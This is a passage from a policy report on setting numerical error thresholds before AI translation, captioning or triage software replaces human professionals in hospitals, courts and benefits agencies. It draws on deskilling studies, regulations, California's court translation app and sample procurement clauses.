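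National figures are consistent with this. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* found that growth in the number of interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, and that translators' pay began to fall relative to the average at about the same time. More recently, the number of translators has fallen. Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* found, by contrast, that translation apps hadn't reduced job postings for language professionals. But postings can hold steady while employment grows more slowly than it would have without the apps, and the study came out in April 2023, when today's language models were still new.

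Google Translate in the early 2010s was much worse than a professional translator, and no careful hospital would have let it replace one. It apparently still reduced demand for translators, because many customers with less at stake found it good enough. A court that sets a strict threshold can therefore still lose its interpreters if the rest of the market accepts a lower one.

A smaller profession isn't necessarily a problem, though, because society needs fewer translators if machines do the easy work well. The study counts jobs, so it can't show whether any court or hospital ran short of people for difficult cases. Languages that had few interpreters to begin with are the most vulnerable to such shortages.

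### Do professionals lose skill when AI helps them?

Keeping professionals in reserve is less useful if they get worse at the job. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

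| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

On days without AI, doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 than before they started using it (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused when it is off.

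A heavier workload is another plausible explanation. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had paused its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that tired or hurried doctors would also find less. He doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, although their habits might change.

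The last column of the table partly supports Osmani's first point. In randomized trials, this kind of software typically raises detection by about 8 percentage points, but doctors using it in Poland found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, something affected the AI days too, such as a busier schedule or a different mix of patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change, which is also somewhat reassuring.

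Sánchez found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 now provides some evidence against it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth, including adenomas) of at least 5 millimeters:

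| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using AI than before. This is a weak result, however, for the same reason that a vendor's "no significant difference" is. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

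Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may fade once doctors go back to working alone. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection didn't decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal." But the doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could have hidden a loss.

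If the loss of skill is temporary, agencies should worry more about outages than about permanently withdrawing a system. A nurse who takes over when the triage software crashes is like the Polish doctors, because she was relying on it the day before and has no time to readjust. If the agency withdraws the software permanently, it can expect her skills to recover. But all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves, with or without AI. After full replacement, a professional in reserve might not handle a case for months, and none of these studies shows how that would affect their skills.

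### When does waiting cost more than it saves?

The case for waiting assumes that professionals are doing the job in the meantime. When nobody is, waiting can cost more than it saves. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, serious errors occur in 25% of medical histories taken without any interpreter and 8% of those taken with the app. At £5,000 per error, the app prevents an average of £850 of harm per patient and costs £5. If 2,000 patients a year have no interpreter, waiting another year saves £10,000 but results in 340 more serious errors, or £1.7 million of harm.

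The decision is also much easier to reverse in this case, because no interpreter loses a post and the hospital can switch the app off immediately if a test goes badly. The main long-term risk is that the hospital uses the app as an excuse never to hire an interpreter. The hospital still needs some evidence before it starts using the app, because an app worse than gestures would turn the £850 benefit into a loss.

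Falling prices strengthen the argument for serving these patients. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, the £5 app would cost about 38p a conversation next year, so a legal-aid charity with £10,000 could cover about 26,000 conversations instead of 2,000.

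The same fall in price adds almost nothing to the case for replacing professionals. Cutting the price from £5 to 38p a case raises the saving from £55 to £59.62 and the break-even point from 1.1% to 1.19% extra errors. Even a free AI would only raise the break-even point to 1.2%. Most of the possible saving is already available at £5, so further gains would have to come mainly from accuracy.

Buyers may not see a 13-fold fall. The five benchmarks behind it cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) used 21,024 posted prices and found that quality-adjusted prices were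 falling at a rate that would roughly halve them each year. The cost of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate longer reasoning and use more computing for each answer.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because Epoch AI measures the lowest price of reaching a fixed score, while a buyer who always moves to the newest model is paying for better answers. An agency with a written threshold is closer to Epoch AI's case, since it can pick the cheapest system that passes. It will still have to pay people to test and monitor that system, and the 13-fold price drop won't apply to their wages.

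Rapid improvement in AI makes waiting more attractive when the current system would lose money. Suppose the court's AI makes 1.5% extra serious errors this year, and a better model next year makes 0.5%. Replacing interpreters now would cost society £20 a case, while replacing them next year would save it £30. By waiting, the court avoids a year of losses and still has its interpreters if the new model is worse than expected.

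Once a system has passed its test, the prospect of a better model next year is a reason to delay only if switching now would lock the court into one vendor or drive away interpreters it may still need. Otherwise, the court can start using the system and upgrade later. A court that always waited for a better model could wait forever, since models will probably keep improving.

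## Who sets these thresholds now, and who should?

Most rules on AI in essential services either ban a use or require a process, such as review by a qualified human. Few set a numerical threshold for reliability. That leaves the agency buying the software and the company selling it to decide how many serious errors the public will be exposed to, often without writing the decision down.

### Who has set a number so far?

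A legislature, a professional body and a possible buyer have each set a threshold. Congress made states with SNAP payment error rates of 6% or more share the cost of benefits. The American College of Surgeons accepts under-triage of up to 5%, and the WHO's interpreting team required a score of 75% from Wordly.

Vendors also set thresholds, though outsiders rarely see them. ClearCaptions uses its own software to decide which calls get a human captioner. That software must contain some kind of cutoff, but users have no way of knowing what it is.

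### Why do American rules on translation pull in different directions?

Hospitals that receive federal money have the clearest rule, 45 CFR Part 92. As in force on July 20, 2026, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to someone's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the language is complex or technical.

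The rule is less clear for spoken interpreting. Hospitals must offer a qualified interpreter, but Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a legal analysis, concludes that the framework "neither clearly encompasses nor excludes" AI. According to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes machine translation as text-based. The review requirement may therefore not cover an app that speaks, and it would be hard to apply to live speech anyway.

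The rule is much more precise about equipment than about errors. Video interpreting must have full-motion pictures without lags or blur, and the image must be large enough to show the interpreter's face. The language help only has to be "accurate and timely." A hospital could therefore break the rule with a grainy picture, but the rule doesn't specify how many mistranslated doses would break it.

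In March 2025 President Trump made English the official language and revoked an earlier order on language access. In a July 14 memo, the Justice Department then encouraged federal agencies to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and use AI for the translations they keep, as reported in Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025). The department described AI as one of several "cost-effective methods for bridging language barriers," according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ considers providing ‘English-only services’* (2025).

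The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* records that the department promised new guidance within 180 days, which meant by about January 10, 2026. In March 2026, the department's *Limited English Proficiency* page still carried a July 2025 notice that the guidance was to come.

The memo applies only to federal agencies, so it conflicts with the hospital rule less than it seems to. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the memo doesn't change the duties of state agencies, hospitals and others that receive federal money. But federal agencies are getting mixed advice. In December 2025, five months after the memo, a federal purchasing guide advised against using machine translation without qualified human review, according to *Language Access in California Courts*.

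The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (May 2026) also called for human reviewers. The Commission accepts AI as a cheaper way to provide language help, so it disagrees with the Justice Department mainly about human review. The Commission can only advise, and HHS didn't answer its questions or provide the documents it requested.

Patients can do little to enforce these rules themselves. The Commission explains that a 2001 Supreme Court decision stops individuals from suing under the main civil rights law on federal funding unless they allege intentional discrimination, so a patient harmed by a careless choice of app would have to rely largely on the government to act.

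### What have courts and legislatures decided?

As introduced, the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 377* (2025) would have let AI replace court interpreters without any test. Any state or local body required to appoint an interpreter could instead have given the person access to AI or "other machine-assisted translation tools." Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting* notes that the bill neither defined these tools nor provided a way to decide when one was good enough. Under that wording, a court might have been able to use a free phone app in a criminal trial.

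The Wisconsin Assembly passed Assembly Bill 377 by 51 votes to 45 in January 2026, and a Senate committee backed it 3 to 2. The bill failed on March 23, and LegiScan's *WI AB377* lists no vote by the full Senate. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 295* (2025), which would have let judges allow AI translation in civil and criminal cases, failed the same day. The American Translators Association, which campaigned against Assembly Bill 377, warns that legislators could reintroduce that bill next session.

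The National Center for State Courts, which advises courts but can't bind them, takes almost the opposite position. Its guide for courts, *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), advises them never to use machine translation in the courtroom. Outside the courtroom, staff could use an app for simple matters such as directions to the bathroom. Even "Where can I file this?" calls for care, since a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their case. The guide also recommends informed consent, a complaints procedure and stored records of the software's input and output.

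This advice fits the evidence on testimony, but it sets no performance level at which the ban should end. Some of its evidence is also old. Spulak cites a 2021 study of Google Translate on emergency department instructions, in which accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights gives similar figures. Software has improved since then, and with a written threshold, a court could test whether it has improved enough.

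The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines for Quality Interpreting in Judicial Proceedings* (2026) in June. The guidelines call for human oversight of AI and a way to correct its errors. They also come closer than most rules to naming a comparator, because they state that communication should be "comparable" to a hearing with a professional interpreter in the room. But they don't specify how comparable it must be.

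California's courts show what can happen when a buyer sets a process but doesn't enforce it. Their translation app, used by at least 32 courts, was supposed to be a last resort for short, simple exchanges at public counters. *Language Access in California Courts* quotes transcripts of its use in conversations about restraining orders and pleas. The app translated a plea of "no contest" into Spanish as "no competition," and turned a Punjabi speaker's "I do not have so much money" into "I have so much money." Reviewers checked some Spanish conversations but none in other languages.

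The legal-aid groups found these errors by requesting court records and having qualified translators compare them with the app's output. They write in their letter that the records are "rife with similar examples," but they don't give an error rate. The courts could have estimated one at any time by checking a random sample.

### Do the EU and New York require a stated level of accuracy?

The European Union's AI Act classes two of the uses discussed here as high-risk: deciding who gets essential public benefits, and sorting emergency calls or patients by urgency. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and vendors must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions. The Act doesn't set a number for "appropriate".

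Declaring accuracy is useful because a hospital could compare two triage products before buying one. But the vendor chooses the measure, and could report overall accuracy for a product that misses a third of emergencies. For most high-risk uses, including benefits decisions, the vendor also assesses its own compliance. Translation gets lighter treatment, as the EU AI Act's introductory text gives translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work that may not count as high-risk.

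These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so little is known yet about how regulators will interpret "appropriate."

New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, originally required continuing human review when state agencies used automated systems for decisions such as public assistance. It also required regular assessments, including tests for accuracy and bias. An amendment in early 2025 narrowed the law, shifting the emphasis to an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of automated hiring tools. Neither version sets a minimum accuracy level. The law also limits the use of AI to displace state employees, which protects their jobs even if the AI makes fewer errors than they do.

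| Who decided | Decision | Number, process or ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | States with high SNAP error rates share the cost of benefits | Number |
| Wisconsin Assembly | AI may replace interpreters (bill failed) | None of these |
| HHS | A human reviews critical machine-translated text | Process |
| FCC | Companies may caption calls with software alone | Process, with no accuracy number |
| European Union | Vendors declare the accuracy of high-risk systems | Process |
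| California's courts | Staff use a translation app only as a last resort | Process |
| WHO's interpreting team, for a possible buyer | Wordly must score 75% | Number |
| American College of Surgeons | Up to 5% under-triage is acceptable | Number |
| National Center for State Courts | No machine translation in the courtroom | Ban (advisory) |
| ClearCaptions | Its software chooses which calls get a captioner | Cutoff set by the company |

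Processes are probably popular because they are easier to agree on. A legislator who votes for human review can say that she is protecting everyone, but one who votes for a limit of one serious error in 1,000 has to defend allowing that one error. A process is also easier to check, since an official can confirm that a translator signed the page without knowing whether the translation is right. But an agency can follow every step and still give the public a dangerous service.

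### Who is best placed to decide?

Professionals know most about errors. An interpreter can hear when a fluent sentence is wrong, but the patient and doctor can't. But professionals are judging their own replacement. The American Translators Association represents more than 6,000 people and companies in the field, and it is unlikely to support a threshold that software could easily pass. Its objections to the Wisconsin bill were still reasonable, because the bill included no test. Professionals should help find errors, preferably without knowing whether a human or a machine made them, but they shouldn't set the threshold.

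Vendors have the most data on how their systems perform, but they also have an obvious reason to want a low threshold. They may know, for example, which accents their software handles badly long before any customer does. A regulator can require them to hand over that data without giving them a say in what counts as acceptable.

The agency buying the system understands the daily work and can see where delays do harm, but it keeps the savings on staff while other people suffer most of the harm from errors. California's courts had a further problem, because counter staff often couldn't tell that the translation app had failed. One Spanish speaker asked for final paperwork on a drunk-driving case (DUI), apparently for an immigration matter. The app turned "DUI" into "IUD," a contraceptive device. The clerk replied that the court had no cases for that person, and may have thought this correctly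 answered an ordinary inquiry.

Elected bodies have the best claim to decide how much harm is tolerable, since they can weigh it against taxes and waiting times, and voters can remove them. That claim is weaker when the people harmed can't vote. About 27 million people in the United States have limited English proficiency, and many of them aren't citizens. Legislators also have little time to set separate thresholds for translating hospital discharge instructions and directions to a courtroom.

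A regulator can do that detailed work, but its position may change with the government. Spulak notes that in 2011 the Justice Department's civil rights staff strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer. By 2025 the department was promoting AI translation to save money. Better software might justify that change, but without a stated accuracy level, nobody can tell whether the software had improved or only the politics had changed.

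### Should users have a say?

Users are the only group that bears the harm directly, and their strongest claim to a say in setting thresholds is that they know how much harm an error does. In one California exchange, an app garbled the explanation of a form, telling a person in Spanish to "sting the judge" to bring down a fever. A clerk might see that as a nuisance, but the form was the person's chance to ask a judge to reduce a $700 fine that they said they couldn't afford.

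Users are much worse than professionals at detecting errors, which suggests that professionals should find the errors and people who have used the service should help judge how serious they are.

Deaf people can also spot when a test measures the wrong thing. A deaf defendant whose main language is a sign language may not be able to follow a trial through captions that are 98% accurate, because the captions are in a second language. CEPEJ advises that captions don't replace a sign language interpreter. Sign languages also use facial expression, gaze and space to convey meaning, so a tester who checked only the hand movements of an automatic signing system would miss some of its errors. Hearing officials may not think of either problem. In the captioning dispute, deaf and hard-of-hearing groups want users to be able to switch to a human captioner, which would give users some control during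 the call.

Language-access groups want a qualified human to approve every machine translation before it reaches a court user, and they call on California to suspend automated translation in its courts (CRLA, *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents*, 2026). Some users might disagree. The groups say in their own letter that San Benito County's self-help center tells people to bring their own interpreter. A person who has nobody to bring might prefer a flawed app to an English form. The court still owes that person an interpreter, but the app may be the best help available that day.

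It is also hard to find out what users want. When the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights surveyed 121 organizations that serve people with limited English, only 20 replied, and even those could report users' views only secondhand. An agency should recruit users directly, pay them for their time and include people who went without help. The Commission recommends that the intended readers review translated documents, and an agency could likewise ask users to review its list of serious errors.

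### Could they share the decision?

An elected body or regulator could set the tolerable level of harm, independent testers could measure it, and users could help define a serious error. That definition can determine whether a system meets the limit. Suppose a court allows a translation app to make serious errors in at most 1% of counter conversations, and testers find 40 mistranslations in 1,000 conversations. Court staff consider six of them serious, so the app appears to be under the limit. People who have been through those proceedings know which missed forms lead to a fine or a lost case, so they count 15, which puts the app over the limit.

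Users could also define "serious" so broadly that nothing would pass. The best check is to apply the same definition to human interpreters. If experienced interpreters fail too, either the definition is too broad or the limit is too strict. Everyone should agree on the definition before seeing the results, because afterward each side would know which errors it needed to reclassify.

Three real cases show what happens when some of these roles are missing:

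| Service | Public limit on errors? | Independent measurement? | Did users help define serious errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP payments | Yes, 6% | Partly, as states sample their own cases | Apparently not |
| Telephone captions | No | Yes, in the FCC's test lab | They advised, but the FCC adopted no definition |
| California's court app | No | Very little | No |

SNAP's error limit has financial consequences, but it leaves out wrongful denials, which applicants would probably have put near the top of any list of serious errors. Setting a limit without users' help can therefore direct a great deal of effort at reducing the wrong errors.

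Captioning is the more worrying case because the FCC had almost everything this proposal calls for and still approved the software without setting a numerical threshold. Dividing up the work isn't enough if a product can enter service before anyone has finished the hardest part.

The arrangement therefore needs a rule for the period before the regulator sets a limit. If software may replace people in the meantime, vendors have no reason to hurry the regulator. If the regulator bans the software completely, people who now have no interpreter may wait years for help that already exists. A reasonable compromise would allow a tested app where no professional is available, but prohibit full replacement until there is a limit. The regulator could start with a provisional limit equal to qualified professionals' rate of serious errors on the same task. Someone would have to measure that rate first,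 which few services have done.

Judges would keep a separate role, because a low error rate doesn't make a practice lawful. Robodebt would have been unlawful even with accurate estimates, and a defendant may have a right to an interpreter however well an AI system performs in tests.

County courts that use the same app can share the expense of independent testing. If the 32 California courts, which all used one app, had shared a test of 3,000 conversations in one language, each would have had to contribute about 94 conversations. They would still have needed to check that local dialects and types of case didn't change the result, but that is a much smaller job than running a full test in every county.

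## How can a public buyer write a threshold into a contract?

A public buyer can make an error limit a condition of the contract, so that a system that exceeds the limit in testing is not deployed, however low its price. Recent buyers have mostly treated accuracy as one desirable feature among several, without setting a numerical limit.

### What do hospitals ask vendors for?

St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, mostly in person and for less than an hour. In July 2026 it asked IT companies to quote for a technological alternative, according to Mc Donagh's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*. Staff would use it when they urgently needed to make themselves understood, and in short appointments where patients answer questions about their medical histories. The essential requirements were ease of use, translation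 quality in a medical context, and compliance with European data protection law. The hospital would then award the contract on cost and functionality.

None of these reported requirements is numerical, and almost any vendor could claim to offer quality in a medical context. The intended use is also riskier than it sounds, because quick questions include "Are you allergic to penicillin?", where an error could harm the patient.

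If a buyer weighs cost against functionality, a low price can make up for mistranslations. Suppose a hospital choosing a translation app awards up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. App A costs €10,000 a year and makes serious errors in 4% of conversations, while app B costs €20,000 and makes them in 0.5%. If A gets 60 points for price and 20 for quality, and B gets 30 and 40, A wins by 80 points to 70. If the hospital first rejected every app with a serious error rate above 1%, it would buy B.

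Companies had until July 22 to send St James's their quotations. A week later Hiqa, Ireland's health information and quality authority, published the country's first national guidance on using AI safely in health and social care (*Overreliance on AI risks ‘deskilling’ health sector staff, report warns*, The Irish Times, 2026). Bidders therefore couldn't have taken the published guidance into account. Ireland's courts may be the next buyer. They spend about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, according to Murphy's *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* (2026).

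Monash Health in Australia has been more cautious. It is testing a translation tool from the company Heidi with real patients, and Lagonsin reports that professional interpreters will continue to handle complex or sensitive conversations. Since 45% of Monash's patients speak a language other than English at home, it can learn much more from its own clinics than from a vendor's marketing. But Heidi is helping to evaluate the tool it is developing, and Lagonsin mentions no error rate that would end the trial. Without one, both partners will be tempted to treat bad results as a reason to improve the tool and continue the trial.

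### How did California's courts choose their translation app?

California's courts compared vendors before choosing one, but they never decided what score would be good enough.

In 2017 a commission on the future of the state's courts recommended piloting voice translation at public counters. It suggested judging the pilot by how often people used it, what it cost, and whether staff and users were satisfied. These criteria didn't include accuracy, so an inaccurate app could have passed if it was cheap and popular. Minimum standards would come only after a successful pilot.

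A working group then tested software from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020) describes the method. Orange County's court supplied scripts of typical counter conversations, which members recorded and each company's software transcribed. Testers saw the four transcripts in random order, without the companies' names, and rated each from 0 to 5. A 3 meant that most words were right and follow-up questions could clear up the rest. Only perfect transcripts were then translated between English and Spanish and rated again.

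| Company | Transcripts rated | Average score | Translations rated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 114 | 3.8 | 37 | 4.0 |
| Amazon | 93 | 3.8 | 37 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 104 | 3.5 | 43 | 3.5 |
| IBM | 112 | 3.6 | 34 | 0.5 |

The group recommended a pilot with only the highest-scoring vendor, because accuracy matters so much in court. IBM's score of 0.5 may reflect a technical fault, since testers gave a 0 when something went wrong.

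Hiding the names was good practice, but the group ranked the four products without setting a pass mark, so even the winner could be unsafe. It also didn't test transcription and translation together. It scored translations only for sentences that at least one company's software had transcribed perfectly, whereas an app used at a counter also translates sentences it has transcribed wrongly. Google's software produced 114 transcripts but only 37 translations. Some testers may have stopped early, but if not, about two-thirds of the recordings had no perfect transcript from any of the four companies.

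The scale was designed for testers who might have no background in judging translations. In one of their scripts, the English line was "My ex-husband will not leave me alone," but the Spanish version said "mi esposo," which means "my husband." The conversation was about custody and a possible restraining order, where the difference could matter. A buyer should have a certified translator check the answer key before anyone uses it to grade software.

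### What happened after the test?

The app went live in July 2021, using Google's technology. The working group had tested only English and Spanish and had advised the pilot to focus on them, but the app offered more than 130 languages and dialects, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025). It used a customized model for Spanish, but the languages the group had not tested got ordinary Google Translate, which was less advanced, and no expert review.

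The council intended the app for counters and self-help centers, but San Benito County's court reported in a survey that it also used the app in the courtroom during emergencies.

That survey is among the exhibits to the legal-aid groups' letter, *Language Access in California Courts*. Court staff gave the app's accuracy 18 ratings, which averaged about 7 out of 10. One respondent in Kings County gave it a 10 without having used it. Another in Placer County gave it a 1, mainly because the tablets weren't working. Two people at Orange County's court gave it a 9 and a 3. Staff who speak only English can judge the app's convenience but not whether its Punjabi is right, so these ratings are nearly useless as a measure of accuracy.

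Complaints were no better as a warning. In fiscal year 2024–25, while the app was in use, the 54 courts that answered another survey reported fewer than ten complaints about language access of any kind, which the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026) calls "extremely low." A contract that suspended the app after, say, 20 complaints would not have suspended it that year, because people rarely complain about a mistranslation they don't know about.

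The service ended on April 24, 2026, according to a notice on California Courts' *CA Courts Translator* website. The notice gives no reason. CRLA wants the council to investigate before courts sign contracts with other vendors for automated interpreting or translation.

The working group was right, though, to advise courts to save the conversations so that someone could study the errors. Nobody studied enough of them at the time, but the legal-aid groups later used the records to find errors that staff and users had missed.

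### When should a pilot grow, and when should it stop?

Ireland's Courts Service tested a different kind of tool in a more sensible order. Its €170,000 system transcribes recordings of hearings so that judges and staff can search them. The Courts Service worried about strong accents and local expressions, so it tested the system on audio from courthouses across the country. Staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). The service reports an error rate of 2.2%, although 585 errors in 30,000 words is slightly under 2%.

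Poor audio caused more trouble than accents, which the service could learn only from its own recordings. This finding suggests that better microphones might help more than better AI. The next step is a small live pilot in which users must check the transcript against the audio before relying on it. That is reasonable if the transcript is used as a search tool. For any use beyond that, the service would need to count serious errors separately in its test.

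Even a test on the buyer's own past cases can mislead. Amsterdam developed Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. An early version wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch ones, so the developers adjusted it. In a live pilot in 2023, the software was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The city dropped the project, though after so much work it would have been easy to adjust the model once more and keep going. A buyer should therefore write down, before a pilot begins, what result will end it.

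Utah's 2026 pilot of AI prescription renewals reduces human review in stages. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class alone. Counting each class separately is wise because a good record with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about antidepressants. But even if the doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. A buyer who copies this approach should also set a maximum number of errors for each stage. Otherwise, a system could advance by completing enough renewals, regardless of how many errors it made.

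### How long would testing take at a hospital like St James's?

The safest first stage for an interpreting app is shadow running. A human interpreter handles the appointment as usual while the app silently translates the same conversation. Graders later compare both versions with the recording, so the hospital learns how often the app and its interpreters each make serious errors.

The time this takes depends on how many patients speak each language. Testing an app against a limit of one serious error in 100 conversations takes 630 conversations if the hospital allows two errors, and a limit of one in 1,000 takes at least 3,000. These are the times at St James's 2025 volumes:

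| Language | Interpreter assignments in 2025 | Time to collect 630 | Time to collect 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 1,852 | 4 months | 1.6 years |
| Russian | 1,564 | 5 months | 1.9 years |
| Romanian | 1,456 | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| Portuguese | 1,033 | 7 months | 2.9 years |
| Polish | 690 | 11 months | 4.3 years |

The times in the table apply only if every patient agrees to a recording and every conversation is of a kind the app might handle. If only half of the conversations meet both conditions, the times double.

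The looser limit is practical in all five languages. The stricter one is barely practical in Ukrainian and not feasible in Polish, because the vendor would replace the model several times in four years. A hospital that needs the stricter limit for Polish has to either test jointly with other hospitals or keep its interpreters.

Shadow running can't show how patients would speak to a tablet or whether they can use it, so the second stage should be a limited launch in which patients use the app while an interpreter listens and can interrupt.

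### What would the clauses look like?

A contract for one task in one language could be short. This example covers routine questions for Ukrainian-speaking adults at an invented hospital about as busy as St James's. The numbers are illustrative, and the hospital should choose its own with clinicians and former patients.

1. Permitted use. The app may interpret appointment arrangements and a fixed list of questions about medical history. It may not interpret consent, diagnoses, changes to medication or discharge instructions.

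2. Serious errors. A serious error is one that could change a patient's treatment or safety, such as a wrong dose or a missed allergy. The hospital attaches a list of examples before testing starts, and graders apply the same list to human interpreters.

3. Acceptance test. The hospital tests the app on 630 of its own recorded conversations, which the vendor has not seen. The app fails if more than two contain a serious error. If interpreters prove clearly more reliable on the same recordings, the app may work only when no interpreter is available.

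4. Limited launch. An interpreter listens to the first 300 live conversations. If more than two contain a serious error, the app returns to shadow running.

5. Monitoring. After the launch, independent graders check ten randomly chosen conversations every week. The vendor gives the hospital the audio and text of every conversation, and the hospital may publish the results.

6. Error reports. Staff and patients can report an error with one button. The vendor must also report any serious error that another customer finds, within two working days.

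7. Suspension. The app stops working alone if graders find three serious errors in any 13-week period, or if the hospital misses its weekly checks for a month. It also stops if an error harms a patient and the vendor can't show within five days that the cause is unlikely to recur.

8. Updates. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model and keeps the old version running in the meantime. The new version has to pass a test with the same limit before patients use it.

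9. Human interpreters. Any patient or member of staff can switch to a telephone interpreter, who must answer within two minutes. The hospital keeps enough interpreters under contract to cover a suspension.

10. Payment. The hospital pays for the test whatever the result, but pays the license fee only once the app passes. The fee stops during a suspension.

11. Expiry. The contract ends after a year unless the hospital confirms in writing that each permitted use is still justified.

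The last clause puts into practice the advice of NCSC, which tells courts to review regularly whether each use of machine translation remains appropriate.

The pass mark in clause 3 is demanding but fair. An app that makes serious errors in one out of 100 conversations has only a 5% chance of passing, while one that makes them in one out of 500 has an 87% chance. An app that makes them in one out of 200 has about a 40% chance, and its vendor might reasonably ask to pay for a longer test.

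Clause 7 lets the app keep working after two serious errors because suspending it after every one would be unworkable. With a serious error in one of every 500 conversations, an app that handled all 1,852 Ukrainian conversations would make about four a year, and human interpreters make some too. Under the three-error rule, this app would trigger a false alarm roughly once every 40 years. If its error rate rose to 3%, the rule would have about a 75% chance of detecting the increase within the first 13 weeks. A hospital that wants to detect it sooner would need to grade more conversations.

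Clause 5 will probably meet the most resistance. Recordings of medical conversations are sensitive, some patients will refuse to be recorded, and a hospital may prefer not to create evidence of its mistakes. But without recordings, neither the hospital nor a patient harmed by the interpreting can find out whether it was accurate. The hospital can limit the risk by storing the recordings itself and deleting most of them once the graders have chosen their sample.

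### What if an agency is too small to run the test?

If grading a conversation costs €30, the acceptance test costs €18,900. A hospital with thousands of interpreted appointments may be able to afford that, but it is far too much for a rural court that handles 100 foreign-language conversations a year at its counter.

A court that small may not need an app. When California's commission made its recommendation in 2017, a certified telephone interpreter cost the state's courts $1.49 to $1.99 a minute, so a five-minute conversation cost at most $10. Testing an app on even 300 conversations at $30 each would cost $9,000, which would have paid for at least nine years of the court's calls.

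Medium-sized agencies can share tests. Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, booked interpreters almost 11,000 times in 17 months. Nearly 29% of those bookings were for Ukrainian, or about 185 a month, compared with about 154 at St James's. Together the two hospitals could collect 3,000 Ukrainian conversations in around nine months, while St James's alone would need 19 months. At €30 a conversation, each hospital would pay €45,000 to test against a limit ten times stricter than the one in the sample contract.

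A national health service could go further and keep a secret bank of recordings in each language, then let any vendor pay to be tested on it. Hospitals would then need only a smaller local check for noise, equipment and dialect. But a gap in the shared test would affect every buyer at once. If the bank contained no recordings of elderly patients, for example, every hospital could approve an app that handles their speech badly, so the local checks should be mandatory.

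### Will vendors accept liability?

Vendors have some good reasons to refuse. They don't control the noise in the emergency department, and staff may use the app for a consent form even if the contract forbids it. Compensating one badly injured patient could cost far more than a vendor earns from the hospital in ten years. A small company that accepted unlimited liability might go bankrupt and be unable to pay the patient in full.

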